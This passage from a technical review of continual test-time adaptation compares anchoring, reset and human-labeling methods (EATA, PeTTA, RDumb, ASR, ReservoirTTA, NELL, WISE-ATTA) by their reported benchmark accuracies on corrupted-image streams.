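Lim and colleagues reran EATA in 2026 with a ResNet-50, the same type of network as in the table above. They measured 0.82% accuracy on CCC-Hard, where Press and colleagues had found 8.7%. The later result counts as a collapse because it is below the source model's 1.3%. On the easier benchmarks, the rerun scored higher than Press and colleagues' results, with 47.8% on the short benchmark, 49.5% on CCC-Easy and 39.2% on CCC-Medium.

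The rerun looks like EATA with a weaker penalty, since lowering λ to 100 had also improved accuracy on the short benchmark and CCC-Medium while reducing it on CCC-Hard. Even if both studies used the same λ, the penalty's strength could have differed because it also depends on the importance scores.

The official EATA code computes these scores from clean ImageNet images. Press and colleagues objected that a deployed model should not have access to such images, so they used the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream instead. Models are usually less confident about corrupted images, which makes the gradients larger. If the leading class has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit is p − 1. Its square is 0.0025 at p = 0.95 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, a hundred times as large. A weight's gradient also depends on other things, but the corrupted images probably gave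 higher importance scores and therefore a stronger penalty.

The method used to compute Fisher information can matter this much in EWC too. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five methods on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks. With λ tuned separately for each method, final accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.1%. But the best λ for a common shortcut, which squares the combined gradient of a whole batch, was orders of magnitude larger than the best λ for the exact calculation. Van de Ven therefore advises against copying λ from another paper unless the implementations match.

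If Lim and colleagues followed the official code, the different importance scores would explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. ETA has no penalty, yet it scored 19.0% on CCC-Medium in the rerun and 1.1% in the earlier study, so the implementations must have differed in some other way too. The benchmark probably didn't cause the disagreement, because a version of ETA with periodic resets scored almost the same on CCC-Hard in both studies (9.8% and 9.6%).

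### Strengthening the anchor as the model drifts: PeTTA

EATA's λ stays fixed however far the model has drifted. Hoang and colleagues tested EATA on a sequence of fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions repeated twenty times, with images arriving in runs dominated by a few classes. Its error rose from 60.4% in the first round to 99.0% in the last, while the source model's error was 82.0%. Repetition alone may not be the cause, since Lim and colleagues repeated four corruptions twenty times and EATA's accuracy rose from 31.3% to 36.4%.

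Hoang and colleagues based their alternative, PeTTA (persistent test-time adaptation), on their analysis of the two-cluster learner, which collapses only if its error rate keeps rising. Their theorem implies that a stored average keeps moving toward the wrong cluster only while the error rate exceeds the fraction of the distance the average has already covered, and moves faster when the learner updates faster. Because a deployed model's error rate cannot be measured without labels, PeTTA uses the distance the model has moved as a warning.

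Like CoTTA, PeTTA uses a student and a slower teacher. For each class, it keeps a running average of the embeddings of the images it assigns to that class. It then computes D, the squared distance between this average and the source model's average for the class, scaled by how much the source embeddings vary. The drift score is

γ = 1 − exp(−D),

averaged over the classes predicted in the current batch. PeTTA multiplies the maximum strength of its weight penalty by γ and the teacher's normal update speed by 1 − γ. With no drift, there is no weight penalty and the teacher learns at full speed. At D = 0.7 both are at about half their maximum, and at D = 3 the penalty is at 95% and the teacher's speed at 5%.

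PeTTA also has an output anchor, which pulls the student's predicted probabilities toward the source model's predictions for the same images. It minimizes the KL divergence between them, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Unlike the weight penalty, this anchor does not depend on the drift score.

On the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, PeTTA's error was 65.3% in the first round, about five points higher than EATA's, but fell to 60.2% by the last round. Hoang and colleagues also measured the average error over all twenty rounds with different parts of the method in place.

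| Version | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty or output anchor | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Fixed weight penalty | 42.0% | 92.9% |
| Weight penalty that grows with drift | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Growing penalty and slowing teacher | 23.9% | 75.7% |
| Output anchor alone | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8% | 60.5% |

Strengthening the weight penalty as the model drifted helped a great deal on CIFAR10-C but hardly at all on ImageNet-C, where the output anchor and the slowing teacher produced most of the improvement. The output anchor probably helped partly because it acts directly on predictions for incoming images. The size of a weight change doesn't reliably indicate how much those predictions will change.

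Hoang and colleagues also tried weighting PeTTA's penalty by Fisher information, as EATA does. On ImageNet-C, this raised the error from 60.5% to 63.8% with one measure of distance between weights and lowered it from 70.8% to 70.0% with another. On CIFAR10-C, the differences were at most 0.3 points. Importance weighting gave no consistent benefit here, though it may matter more in a method without an output anchor.

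In Lim and colleagues' tests, PeTTA beat the source model at every level of CCC, with accuracies of 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0% from easy to hard, and so avoided EATA's collapse on CCC-Hard. But it was far less accurate than EATA on the two easier levels, and on the short benchmark it reached only 31.6%, compared with EATA's 47.8%. Press and colleagues had achieved higher accuracy at all three levels (42.6%, 27.9% and 6.8%) just by recomputing the normalization statistics. PeTTA did better in Hoang and colleagues' own CCC test, averaging 36% accuracy over 80,000 batches, compared with 17% for the source model. They acknowledge that a penalty of this kind cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

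## Resetting the whole model or part of it: RDumb and ASR

CoTTA, ROID, EATA and PeTTA all constrain the learner at every step, which slows useful changes as well as harmful ones. A periodic reset lets the learner adapt without constraint for a while, then erases everything it has learned. Press and colleagues built RDumb, a very simple reset method, as a baseline for judging more elaborate ones. Its average accuracy was higher than every other method they tested.

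### RDumb

RDumb trains with ETA's objective, which omits EATA's weight penalty. After every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, it resets the trained weights to their source values. A CCC run includes about 117 resets. Because the schedule is fixed, RDumb needs neither labels nor a way to detect collapse.

RDumb averaged 37.9% accuracy over five benchmarks (the three levels of CCC and two shorter sequences of corruptions), compared with 35.5% for EATA and 25.8% for ETA without resets. Its lead over EATA was largest on the short ImageNet-C sequence, at 46.5% against 41.8%, and smallest on CCC-Hard, at 9.6% against 8.7%. Resets helped even on the short ImageNet-C sequence, where ETA without resets did not collapse and scored 43.8%.

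RDumb also worked better with the vision transformer on which EATA had failed. It reached 50.2% on CCC-Medium, 8.2 points above the unadapted model. Press and colleagues tested nine networks in all. RDumb beat EATA on seven of them in CCC-Medium, but only five in CCC-Hard.

### How often to reset

Press and colleagues chose the interval of 1,000 steps by trying six intervals on four corruptions that they had kept out of the main tests. They repeated these corruptions at the highest severity until the model had seen 750,000 images. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation from their averages. For example, if the first 125 steps after a reset average 42.1% and the first 250 average 44.4%, then steps 126 to 250 must average 46.7%.

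| Steps between resets | Average accuracy | Implied accuracy in the added steps |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1% | 42.1% (steps 1–125) |
| 250 | 44.4% | 46.7% (steps 126–250) |
| 500 | 46.0% | 47.6% (steps 251–500) |
| 1,000 | 46.7% | 47.4% (steps 501–1,000) |
| 1,500 | 46.5% | 46.1% (steps 1,001–1,500) |
| 2,000 | 46.4% | 46.1% (steps 1,501–2,000) |

The calculation assumes that the images are equally hard at every point in the cycle, and rounding could shift the last two values by a few tenths of a point. Even so, it shows that the averages rise steeply and then hardly fall because the model is poor just after a reset, improves quickly and then declines slowly. When Press and colleagues ran ETA on each corruption separately, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen.

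Resetting too often hurt accuracy much more than resetting too rarely. An interval of 125 steps lost 4.6 points compared with the best setting, while one of 2,000 steps lost 0.3. On harder images, though, a model can decline fast enough between resets to cancel its gains. On CCC-Hard with a Swin transformer, another type of image network, RDumb averaged 8.0%, below the unadapted model's 9.3%. This counts as collapse by Press and colleagues' definition, even though RDumb returned to the source weights every 1,000 steps.

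### The cost of a full reset

Lim and colleagues ran RDumb on CCC-Hard and compared accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with accuracy in the ten batches after. About 60% of the resets immediately raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, which is more than RDumb's mean accuracy over the whole run (9.8%). Many resets must therefore have come when accuracy was unusually high.

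The immediate loss from a reset works out to about two points on average. The resets were still worthwhile, because ETA without them scored only 0.3%.

After a harmful reset, RDumb took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up a fifth of all adaptation steps, but only 40% of the resets were harmful, so the share is closer to 9%. They also set a demanding target for recovery, which was the accuracy on the best single batch of the ten before the reset.

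### ASR

Lim and colleagues' own method, ASR (adaptive and selective reset), tries to avoid this waste by resetting only when the model seems close to collapse and by leaving part of it alone. ASR can be added to ETA, EATA, ROID and similar methods. At each step it works as follows, with the settings used for a ResNet-50:

1. **Measure how concentrated the predictions are.** ASR averages the network's raw class scores over the batch, converts the averages into probabilities p(c), and computes C = Σ p(c) log p(c). This is entropy with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the probability is spread evenly and 0 if one class has all of it.
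2. **Compare C with a moving threshold.** The threshold starts at −log(500), or about −6.2. If C is above it, ASR resets part of the model and returns the threshold to its starting value. Otherwise, the threshold moves a little toward C.
3. **Choose how many layers to reset.** ASR always resets at least the half of the layers nearest the output. The share is 0.5 plus 20 times the amount by which C exceeds the threshold, up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 resets all of them.
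4. **Recover important weights.** A penalty weighted by Fisher information, like EATA's, pulls the weights toward an average of their values before earlier resets.

Averaging the raw scores before converting them gives more influence to images with large scores, whose predictions are usually the confident ones that drive self-training. When Lim and colleagues instead converted each image's scores first and then averaged the probabilities, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69%. With ASR's order, C tracked an ETA model's accuracy on CCC-Hard, with a correlation of magnitude 0.88. The magnitude was still 0.77 after they removed the largest 10% of the scores, so a few extreme values did not produce the correlation.

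ASR resets the layers near the output because earlier research found that wrong labels damage those layers first. It assumes that the layers near the input stay useful for longer.

ASR also adjusts to the difficulty of the images. It computes φ, the share of images in the batch that the adapted model and the source model classify differently. At each step, the threshold moves a fraction 0.15(1 − φ) of the way toward C, which is 7.5% if the models disagree on half the images but only 0.3% if they disagree on 98%. The strength of the recovery penalty is proportional to φ², so the model relies more on what it learned earlier when the current images are hard.

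#### Storing knowledge without storing errors

Unlike EATA's penalty, the recovery penalty pulls toward weights that the model itself produced. This can preserve what the model has learned about fog or noise, but it could also preserve errors.

ASR reduces this risk by averaging all the weights since the last reset equally, because the latest ones are the most likely to be corrupted. At each reset, it blends 10% of this average into a long-term store.

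Late resets can let enough damage into the stored weights to make the recovery step harmful, at least in ETA. On four recurring corruptions, ETA with ASR averaged 36.9% accuracy. When Lim and colleagues made ASR wait until C exceeded the threshold by 0.01, accuracy fell to 28.3%, below the 35.9% of ETA without resets. With ROID, the same delay reduced accuracy from 41.6% to 38.1%.

### Results on CCC

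ASR improved on periodic resets at every level of CCC, with by far the largest gains on CCC-Hard.

| Accuracy | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.24% | 19.03% | 0.32% |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.47% | 39.42% | 9.77% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.20% | 41.88% | 17.10% |
| ROID | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

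RDumb's resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the two easier levels. ROID already pulls its weights back toward the source model, so on those levels the resets had little accumulated damage to undo and mainly discarded useful learning.

To find out which parts of ASR mattered, Lim and colleagues removed them one at a time from the ROID version, using one CCC run for each level.

| Version | Accuracy on CCC-Hard |
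|---|---|
| ROID without ASR | 11.81% |
| Full ASR | 21.36% |
| Resets at fixed intervals of 20,000 steps | 17.16% |
| All layers reset each time | 15.99% |
| No recovery of important weights | 20.18% |
| Fixed recovery strength | 20.27% |
| Fixed threshold speed | 20.70% |

Most of the gain comes from when ASR resets and how much of the model it resets, but the amount doesn't need to vary much. Always resetting the last half of the layers gave 20.8%, almost as good as the full method, while always resetting 20% of them gave 16.8%. ASR's minimum of one half therefore probably matters more than its formula for resetting more than that.

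Fixed reset intervals worked differently in ASR than in RDumb. Of the four that Lim and colleagues tried, 20,000 steps worked best, while RDumb's interval of 1,000 steps reduced ASR's accuracy on CCC-Easy to 16.0%. This may be because frequent partial resets leave damage in the layers they don't reset and repeatedly add that damage to the recovery store.

ASR's settings came from 5% of a CCC-Hard run, which may have favored it on that benchmark. The same settings also worked on the other benchmarks, though a vision transformer needed different ones. With that transformer, ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard rose from 14.3% to 25.7% with periodic resets and to 28.1% with ASR, so periodic resets alone achieved most of the improvement. With a much smaller transformer, ROID scored 0.10% on CCC-Hard, the level of random guessing, whether it used periodic resets, ASR or no resets.

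The extra calculations raised ROID's processing time from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds per batch. The additional memory was negligible.

### Twenty visits to the same corruptions

Lim and colleagues' test with recurring corruptions better measures what a model loses when it is reset. The model goes through the same four corruptions (three kinds of noise and reduced contrast) twenty times, with 5,000 images of each per round. A learner that keeps its knowledge should do better in later rounds.

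| Accuracy | First visit | Twentieth visit | Mean of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 35.32% | 38.02% | 37.96% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 35.60% | 35.75% | 37.18% |
| ROID with ASR | 35.66% | 42.96% | 41.56% |

RDumb's mean accuracy is a fairer measure than a comparison of its first and last visits, which makes it look as if RDumb learned almost nothing. One visit takes a little over 300 steps, so a reset comes about every third visit, and the twentieth and last visit ran on a model that had just been reset. Over the whole test, RDumb's accuracy moved up and down between about 35% and 38.5%. Full resets lowered mean accuracy by 0.8 points compared with ROID alone.

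ASR's advantage outweighs that drawback. ROID without resets stopped improving after two or three visits, while ROID with ASR kept improving and ended five points higher. Without the recovery of earlier weights, ASR's accuracy on the last visit was 41.2%, so the recovery explains some of the difference. But 41.2% is still three points above ROID without resets. Since ROID had not collapsed, resetting part of the model did more than prevent collapse.

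With ETA, the benefit of ASR took longer to appear. The combination was less accurate than ETA alone for the first seven visits, starting at 28.7% against 30.6%, but ended at 39.1% against 35.8%. A system that will meet each condition only once or twice might therefore be less accurate with ASR.

RDumb also did worse than ASR when the corruptions changed at irregular times, so the test's regular schedule was not responsible for its weaker results. In this version, ROID with RDumb again ended where it had started, at about 34%, while ROID with ASR rose from 35.1% to 41.3%. When Lim and colleagues randomized the length of each stage of CCC-Hard, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, and ASR raised it to 21.6%.

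### When the inputs really are skewed

Because ASR has no labels, a skewed stream of images could trigger an unnecessary reset. A camera on a motorway records mostly cars and trucks, so a correct model's predictions there could look much like a collapsing model's.

Lim and colleagues give two replies. The first is that the threshold adapts. They argue that if skewed predictions are normal for a stream, the moving average of past concentration also rises, so only a further increase triggers a reset.

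The published algorithm does not seem to support this. The threshold moves toward C only when C is at or below it, so between resets it can fall but never rise. After a reset it returns to a fixed starting value, regardless of what is normal for the stream. If the inputs were skewed enough to keep C above that value, ASR would reset on every batch.

The experiments are more favorable to ASR. ROID with ASR scored 49.1% when images arrived with their classes correlated over time and 49.5% when the order was random. ROID alone and ROID with RDumb lost about as much, so the correlation did not seem to hurt ASR's trigger in particular. However, this test had 50,000 images per corruption from all 1,000 classes, so it was milder than a stream in which most classes almost never appear.

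Lim and colleagues also reply that false alarms do little harm and may even help. A batch with very concentrated predictions pushes the model toward a few classes even when the predictions are correct, so they argue that it is worth interrupting updates on such batches.

To test this, they set aside a batch with evenly distributed classes. Whenever the incoming images triggered a reset, they checked whether the model's predictions on the balanced batch were also too concentrated. If not, they counted the reset as a false alarm. Lowering the trigger threshold produced more false alarms, and accuracy rose.

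This is good evidence that ASR tolerates some false alarms, but it comes from one sequence of corruptions with ROID, and a lower threshold may also have improved accuracy just by catching real problems earlier. False alarms also do less harm with ASR than they would with RDumb. On CCC-Hard, 38% of ASR's resets lowered accuracy at first, nearly the same share as for RDumb, but the average loss was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

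The concentration measure is also limited in practice because it needs a batch of images. On a CCC-Easy run, ROID with ASR scored 25.6% with four images per batch and 6.5% with two. Lim and colleagues report that methods of this type perform near chance when given one image at a time.

*EBaR* (Ma and Qiao, 2025) addresses that case by collecting single images in two small buffers, one for confident predictions and one for uncertain ones, and training when a buffer is full. Its resets depend on a separate clock for each weight rather than on the predictions in a batch. At every step, the clock advances by a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to how much the weight has just changed. When the clock passes a limit, the weight moves back toward its source value and the clock restarts. Weights that change a lot on new kinds of images are therefore reset more often, while those that hardly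 change keep their adapted values for longer.

### Resetting when the images change

A system can reset when it detects a new kind of image, instead of looking for signs of collapse. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps a frozen copy of the source model next to the adapting one. For each batch, the frozen copy computes the mean and variance of the signals inside its last block of layers. The system uses the KL divergence to compare these with a running average from earlier batches. If the divergence jumps to more than 15 standard deviations above its recent mean, the adapting model returns to its source weights.

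With this detector, Tent's mean error on a sequence of fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions fell from 69.5% to 60.1%. The error was only slightly lower, at 59.9%, when the experimenters instead supplied the exact point at which each corruption began.

The detector uses a frozen network, so errors in the adapting model cannot distort its signal, although they can in ASR. But the detector also doesn't measure how well adaptation is going, so if the images stay the same for a long time, Tent could collapse without triggering a reset.

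Niloy and colleagues acknowledge that small changes are harder to detect. When they repeated a CIFAR100-C test at the lowest severity, where the corruptions are barely visible, their method found only some of the changes. Its error was 25.2%, compared with 26.7% for Tent without resets and 24.4% when the changes were known. They argue that adaptation does less damage when the images differ so little. That is true of this test, but a long series of small changes, as in CCC, could carry a model far from its starting conditions without producing a clear jump.

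Lim and colleagues compared several triggers by adding each to ROID and leaving out ASR's recovery and adjustment steps.

| When the model resets | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.74% | 40.19% | 11.81% |
| Predictions become extremely confident (SAR) | 49.73% | 40.06% | 5.29% |
| Every 1,000 steps (RDumb) | 49.56% | 39.77% | 14.06% |
| Images differ greatly from the source data (DA-TTA) | 45.98% | 35.76% | 15.53% |
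| Predictions become unusually concentrated (ASR) | 50.70% | 41.72% | 19.36% |

DA-TTA's trigger helped on CCC-Hard but did about four points worse on each of the easier levels. A model can be adapting successfully to images that differ greatly from the source data, and a reset at that point removes the learning those images require. ASR also chooses which layers to reset, so its lead in this comparison does not come from better timing alone.

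### Keeping a separate model for each condition

If different kinds of images require different weights, another option is to store each adapted model and reuse it when its conditions return. *ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate, frozen network that summarizes the visual style of each batch, such as its texture. When a batch's style is far from all previous ones, the system creates a new model by copying the stored one whose predictions on the batch are the most confident and varied. Otherwise, it updates only the model with the closest style. To make predictions, it uses a weighted average of the stored models' weights. It needs to store only each model's trainable weights, and it caps the number of models.

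Vray and colleagues also offer a theory of drift. If each training step adds random variation to the weights, the variance after t steps is about tη²V, where η is the learning rate and V is the average variance of the gradients, so it grows without limit. Averaging with the source weights, as ROID does, keeps the variance below η²Vα²/(1 − α²), where α is the share of the current weights kept at each step. With ROID's α of 0.99, this limit is about 49 steps' worth of variation. By the first formula, RDumb would build up 1,000 steps' worth before each reset.

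The theory covers only random wandering. Its theorem on leaving the region of good performance assumes that the average weights move toward the best ones for the task. A model that reinforces its own mistakes violates that assumption because its average weights move in the wrong direction. Using separate models does not solve this problem, since each still trains on its own predictions.

The results match that concern. In Lim and colleagues' tests, adding ReservoirTTA to ETA raised accuracy on CCC-Easy from 43.2% to 48.9%, but on CCC-Hard the combination reached only 1.15%, below the source model's 1.27%. Adding ReservoirTTA to ROID raised accuracy on CCC-Hard from 12.5% to 13.7%, a smaller gain than either RDumb or ASR produced.

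On the twenty repeated visits, where stored models should be most useful, ROID with ReservoirTTA averaged 36.8%, about a point less than ROID alone. Vray and colleagues, however, report that ReservoirTTA outperformed RDumb, CoTTA and PeTTA in their own tests with recurring conditions. Three of the four corruptions in Lim and colleagues' test are similar kinds of noise, so a single model may have been able to use what it learned from one on the others, while separate models could not.

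*Dynamic Model-Bank Test-Time Adaptation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) presents DMSUTA, a system that keeps a bank of saved models. It selects several of them for each recording according to their confidence and uncertainty, and removes models that may have collapsed. Like a reset, removing a model guards against collapse, but it leaves the other models and their learning intact.

### Resets that restore the ability to learn

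Researchers in deep reinforcement learning use resets for a different reason. An agent learns from rewards while acting in an environment, and long training can make its network less able to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. These resets replace trained weights with new random ones, whereas RDumb goes back to a trained source model.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues showed that agents can overfit to their earliest experience. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, trained it on them 100,000 times, and then continued training as normal. The agent never recovered, even after collecting far more data. In another experiment, a new network learned well from data that a struggling agent had collected, so the problem was in the agent's network, not its data.

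The remedy in "The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" was to reinitialize some or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, and often ended higher than before. The resets covered only the last layer for Atari games and the whole agent for several robot-control tasks.

*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in supervised learning, where every label was correct. The network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Its accuracy was close to 90% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen to about that of a linear classifier. The paper's method, continual backpropagation, prevented the decline by continually reinitializing a very small share of the network's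 least useful units.

A network can therefore get worse over time without any false labels, and resets can help even when the learner's information is sound. But these learners could recover from losing their weights because Nikishin and colleagues' agents kept their recorded rewards, and Dohare and colleagues' networks kept receiving correct labels. A test-time classifier has neither, and with random weights it would produce random pseudo-labels, so RDumb and ASR have to return to a model that already works.

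ASR, published in 2026, nevertheless resembles this work in that it resets the layers near the output and keeps a record of earlier learning, although the record consists of averaged weights rather than experience. Its gains over ROID on the twenty visits, in a test where ROID never collapsed, could partly reflect a restored ability to learn. Lim and colleagues did not separate that effect from the removal of accumulated errors. Training the same network on the same images with correct labels, with and without the resets, could separate them. If the resets still helped, false pseudo-labels could not fully explain the gains.

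## Buying a few human labels during operation

Restored weights, penalties and resets limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, but they don't show which labels were wrong. A person can often tell, but human labels are slow and expensive to get, so systems that use them are designed to request as few as possible.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program designed to run forever, extracting facts from web pages and training on them to extract more. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

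Four components of NELL looked for more facts. One learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X". Another searched lists and tables on web pages, a third classified names by their wording and spelling, and the last inferred new facts from old ones with learned rules. NELL accepted a candidate fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several components proposed it. These became training examples for the next round, and this version of NELL never withdrew an accepted fact.

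In NELL's first 22 rounds, 90% of the newly accepted facts were correct. The share fell to 71% in the next 22 rounds and 57% in the 22 after that. Each estimate comes from only 100 sampled facts, but the decline is much too large to be sampling error. This was partly because NELL found the easiest facts first. Carlson and colleagues also found that mistakes led to further mistakes. NELL had correctly classified "cookies" as baked goods, and from web pages about browsers it then learned that "X are enabled in" is a phrase about baked goods. That phrase led it to classify "persistent cookies" as baked goods, and the spelling component gave the same wrong answer because the name ended in "cookies".

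The damage varied by category. All sampled entries in the record label category were correct throughout, while precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero as casino spam filled the category. NELL accepted 2,472 entries as card games in the last period, more than four times as many as in the first.

Before round 100, people only approved or rejected the inference rules, which took a few minutes every ten rounds. Broader reviews began at round 100. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that reviewers then spent five minutes on each of the 182 categories and relations every ten rounds, or about 15 hours per review.

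In the first review, three quarters of the categories and relations needed little or no correction, but the other 45 needed a lot. The "emotions" category had started well, with entries such as shame and guilt, but had grown to 2,636 entries, including "policy relevance", and NELL had learned "browser with JavaScript" as a phrase that introduces an emotion. In such cases, reviewers deleted everything NELL had extracted after a certain round and labeled some of the wrong entries as negative examples. The review therefore combined a partial reset with fresh ground truth, and someone who had looked at the results chose how far back to reset.

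In a chart by Mitchell and colleagues, the precision of the whole collection appears to fall from 90% to 71%, then rise to 87% by October 2010, after the reviews had begun. Deleting wrong facts raises precision immediately, so this recovery doesn't measure how much NELL improved at extracting new ones.

Results from later years are encouraging but hard to attribute to the reviews. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that people flagged 85,088 wrong facts over the first 802 rounds, or 2.4 a month for each category or relation. The largest burst came just after round 100. NELL's accuracy on its most confident extractions continued to rise through 2016, even as people flagged fewer errors, but the team also added new extraction methods during those years and did not run a comparison without human feedback. Some errors also survived, such as NELL's confident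 classification of phrases ending in "layer", like "cloud layer", as positions in sports teams. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, a learner working alone can check its conclusions for consistency but not for correctness.

### Adding labels to the adaptation loss

Active test-time adaptation brings human correction to deployed classifiers. The system requests correct labels for a few of the incoming images and trains on them alongside its own predictions. The usual loss is

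L = λ_sup L_sup + λ_ent L_ent.

L_ent is the batch's average prediction entropy, which Tent minimizes. L_sup is the average of −log p(y) over the labeled images, where p(y) is the probability the model gives the correct class y. The weights λ_sup and λ_ent set the balance between the two losses.

The label matters most when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the model gives a foggy picture of a valley 90% "geyser", 5% "valley" and 5% "cliff". The entropy of this prediction is only 0.39, and minimizing it would make "geyser" even more probable. The loss on the correct label is −log 0.05, or 3.0, and minimizing that raises the probability of "valley" instead. In Hardt's equation, labels like this make α, the influence of the truth on the training data, greater than zero.

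Earlier methods use human labels from every batch, with SimATTA and HILTTA using three per batch. EATTA, published by Guowei Wang and Changxing Ding in 2025, uses one. It chooses which image to label by how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the network's internal features. EATTA is unrelated to EATA, which uses no labels and penalizes changes to important weights.

### How WISE-ATTA spends its labels

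A fixed number of labels per batch means that the cost grows for as long as the system runs, whether or not the labels are still useful. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, propose a method that also decides when to ask. The operator sets a rate r, the share of batches from which the system may request one label. For each batch, WISE-ATTA does the following:

1. It counts the images whose prediction entropy is below 40% of the maximum, the same limit that EATA uses.
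2. It compares this count with those of the last 250 batches, and requests a label if the new count ranks in the top share q. The share is q = r + (rt − u)/50, limited to between 0 and 1, where t is the number of batches so far and u is the number of labels already used.
3. If it requests a label, it chooses the image whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of a slowly moving average of the model.

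With r = 0.2, an even pace would use 20 labels in the first 100 batches. If the system has already used 25, q falls to 0.1, and the next batch must rank in the top tenth to get a label. Another rule makes the system request a label whenever it falls more than one label behind the even pace.

The system can therefore get well ahead of the even pace but never far behind it. Huzaifa and colleagues found that WISE-ATTA used more of its labels early in the stream. They consider this desirable because the model is least adapted to the new images then and has the most to gain. They may be right, but the pacing rule would favor early labeling even if early labels were no more useful than late ones.

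#### Asking when the model is confident

Active learning methods usually select the inputs a model is least certain about for labeling. WISE-ATTA instead favors batches with many confident predictions, on the theory that the model is then stable enough for one label to produce a reliable update. When Huzaifa and colleagues chose batches by mean entropy, error rose by an average of 0.82 percentage points.

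This choice assumes that confident predictions are usually right, which is not true of a collapsing model. In the extreme case, it might be confident about all 64 images in every batch. Each batch would then tie with the highest recent count, and the published rule would trigger a label request every time, regardless of the pacing. That would exceed the label budget, though at a time when the model badly needed correction.

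Within a batch, WISE-ATTA avoids labeling the most uncertain images, which gave the weakest results when labeled. Their predictions had hardly changed in recent steps, which suggests that they were simply ambiguous. The moving average keeps 90% of its old value after each batch, so the comparison in step 3 mainly detects changes over the last several batches. Unlike the anchors in earlier sections, this average does not constrain the model.

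#### Where the label acts

Entropy minimization updates only the normalization layers, as in Tent, but a label also updates the network's final layer. Updating deeper layers with a single label often increased the error, and the increase was sharp in the later blocks of a ResNet-50.

Huzaifa and colleagues set λ_sup to 0.9 and λ_ent to 0.1. Since L_sup averages over one image and L_ent over 64, the labeled image has 576 times the weight of any other image in the loss, though it makes up only 1.6% of the batch.

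### What the labels buy

Huzaifa and colleagues tested the methods on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. In one version, the model adapted to all the corruptions without a reset. In the other, it returned to its source weights whenever the corruption changed.

| Method | Labels per batch | Error without resets | Error with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
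| Tent | 0 | 70.9% | 56.9% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| SimATTA | 3 | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% | 51.6% |

Without resets, WISE-ATTA's error with one label per batch was 3.6 points lower than ETA's. Over 750,000 images, about 11,700 labels prevented 27,000 mistakes, or 2.3 per label. At half the label budget, each label prevented about 3.5 mistakes. Part of the half-budget gain came from choosing when to request labels, since the error rose from 54.2% to 54.9% when the experimenters spread the requests evenly over the stream.

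Resets lowered the error more than labels did in this test. ETA with resets and no labels had an error of 52.0%, better than WISE-ATTA with a label in every batch but no resets. With resets, adding labels lowered the error by only 0.4 points. Without resets, labels therefore seem to have helped mostly by repairing damage carried over from earlier corruptions, which a reset removes without any labels.

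The comparison favors resets because the experimenters supplied the timing of each change. A deployed system would have to detect changes to know when to reset, but not to use labels. A detector like Niloy and colleagues' can miss mild changes.

#### Smaller budgets

Two other benchmarks each contain only one broad kind of shift. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as cartoons and sculptures, of 200 classes, and ImageNet-K has 50,000 sketches of 1,000 classes. Labeling one image per batch in a fifth of the batches lowered WISE-ATTA's error from 58.02% to 53.90% on the renditions with a ResNet-50, and from 66.78% to 59.12% on the sketches with a vision transformer. Labeling an image in 60% of the batches worked nearly as well as labeling one in every batch.

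A fifth of the batches amounts to only about 94 labels for the renditions and 156 for the sketches. Most of the 1,000 sketch classes can't have received a label, so the labels must have helped mainly by improving what the classes share.

These gains look much smaller beside ETA, which scored 54.0% and 59.4% in the same two settings without any labels. WISE-ATTA's baseline without labels was weak, and with this few labels it did little better than ETA did by choosing better images for self-training. With a label in every batch, WISE-ATTA beat ETA more clearly, by 2.8 and 2.2 points. Combining labels with ETA's image selection might do better still.

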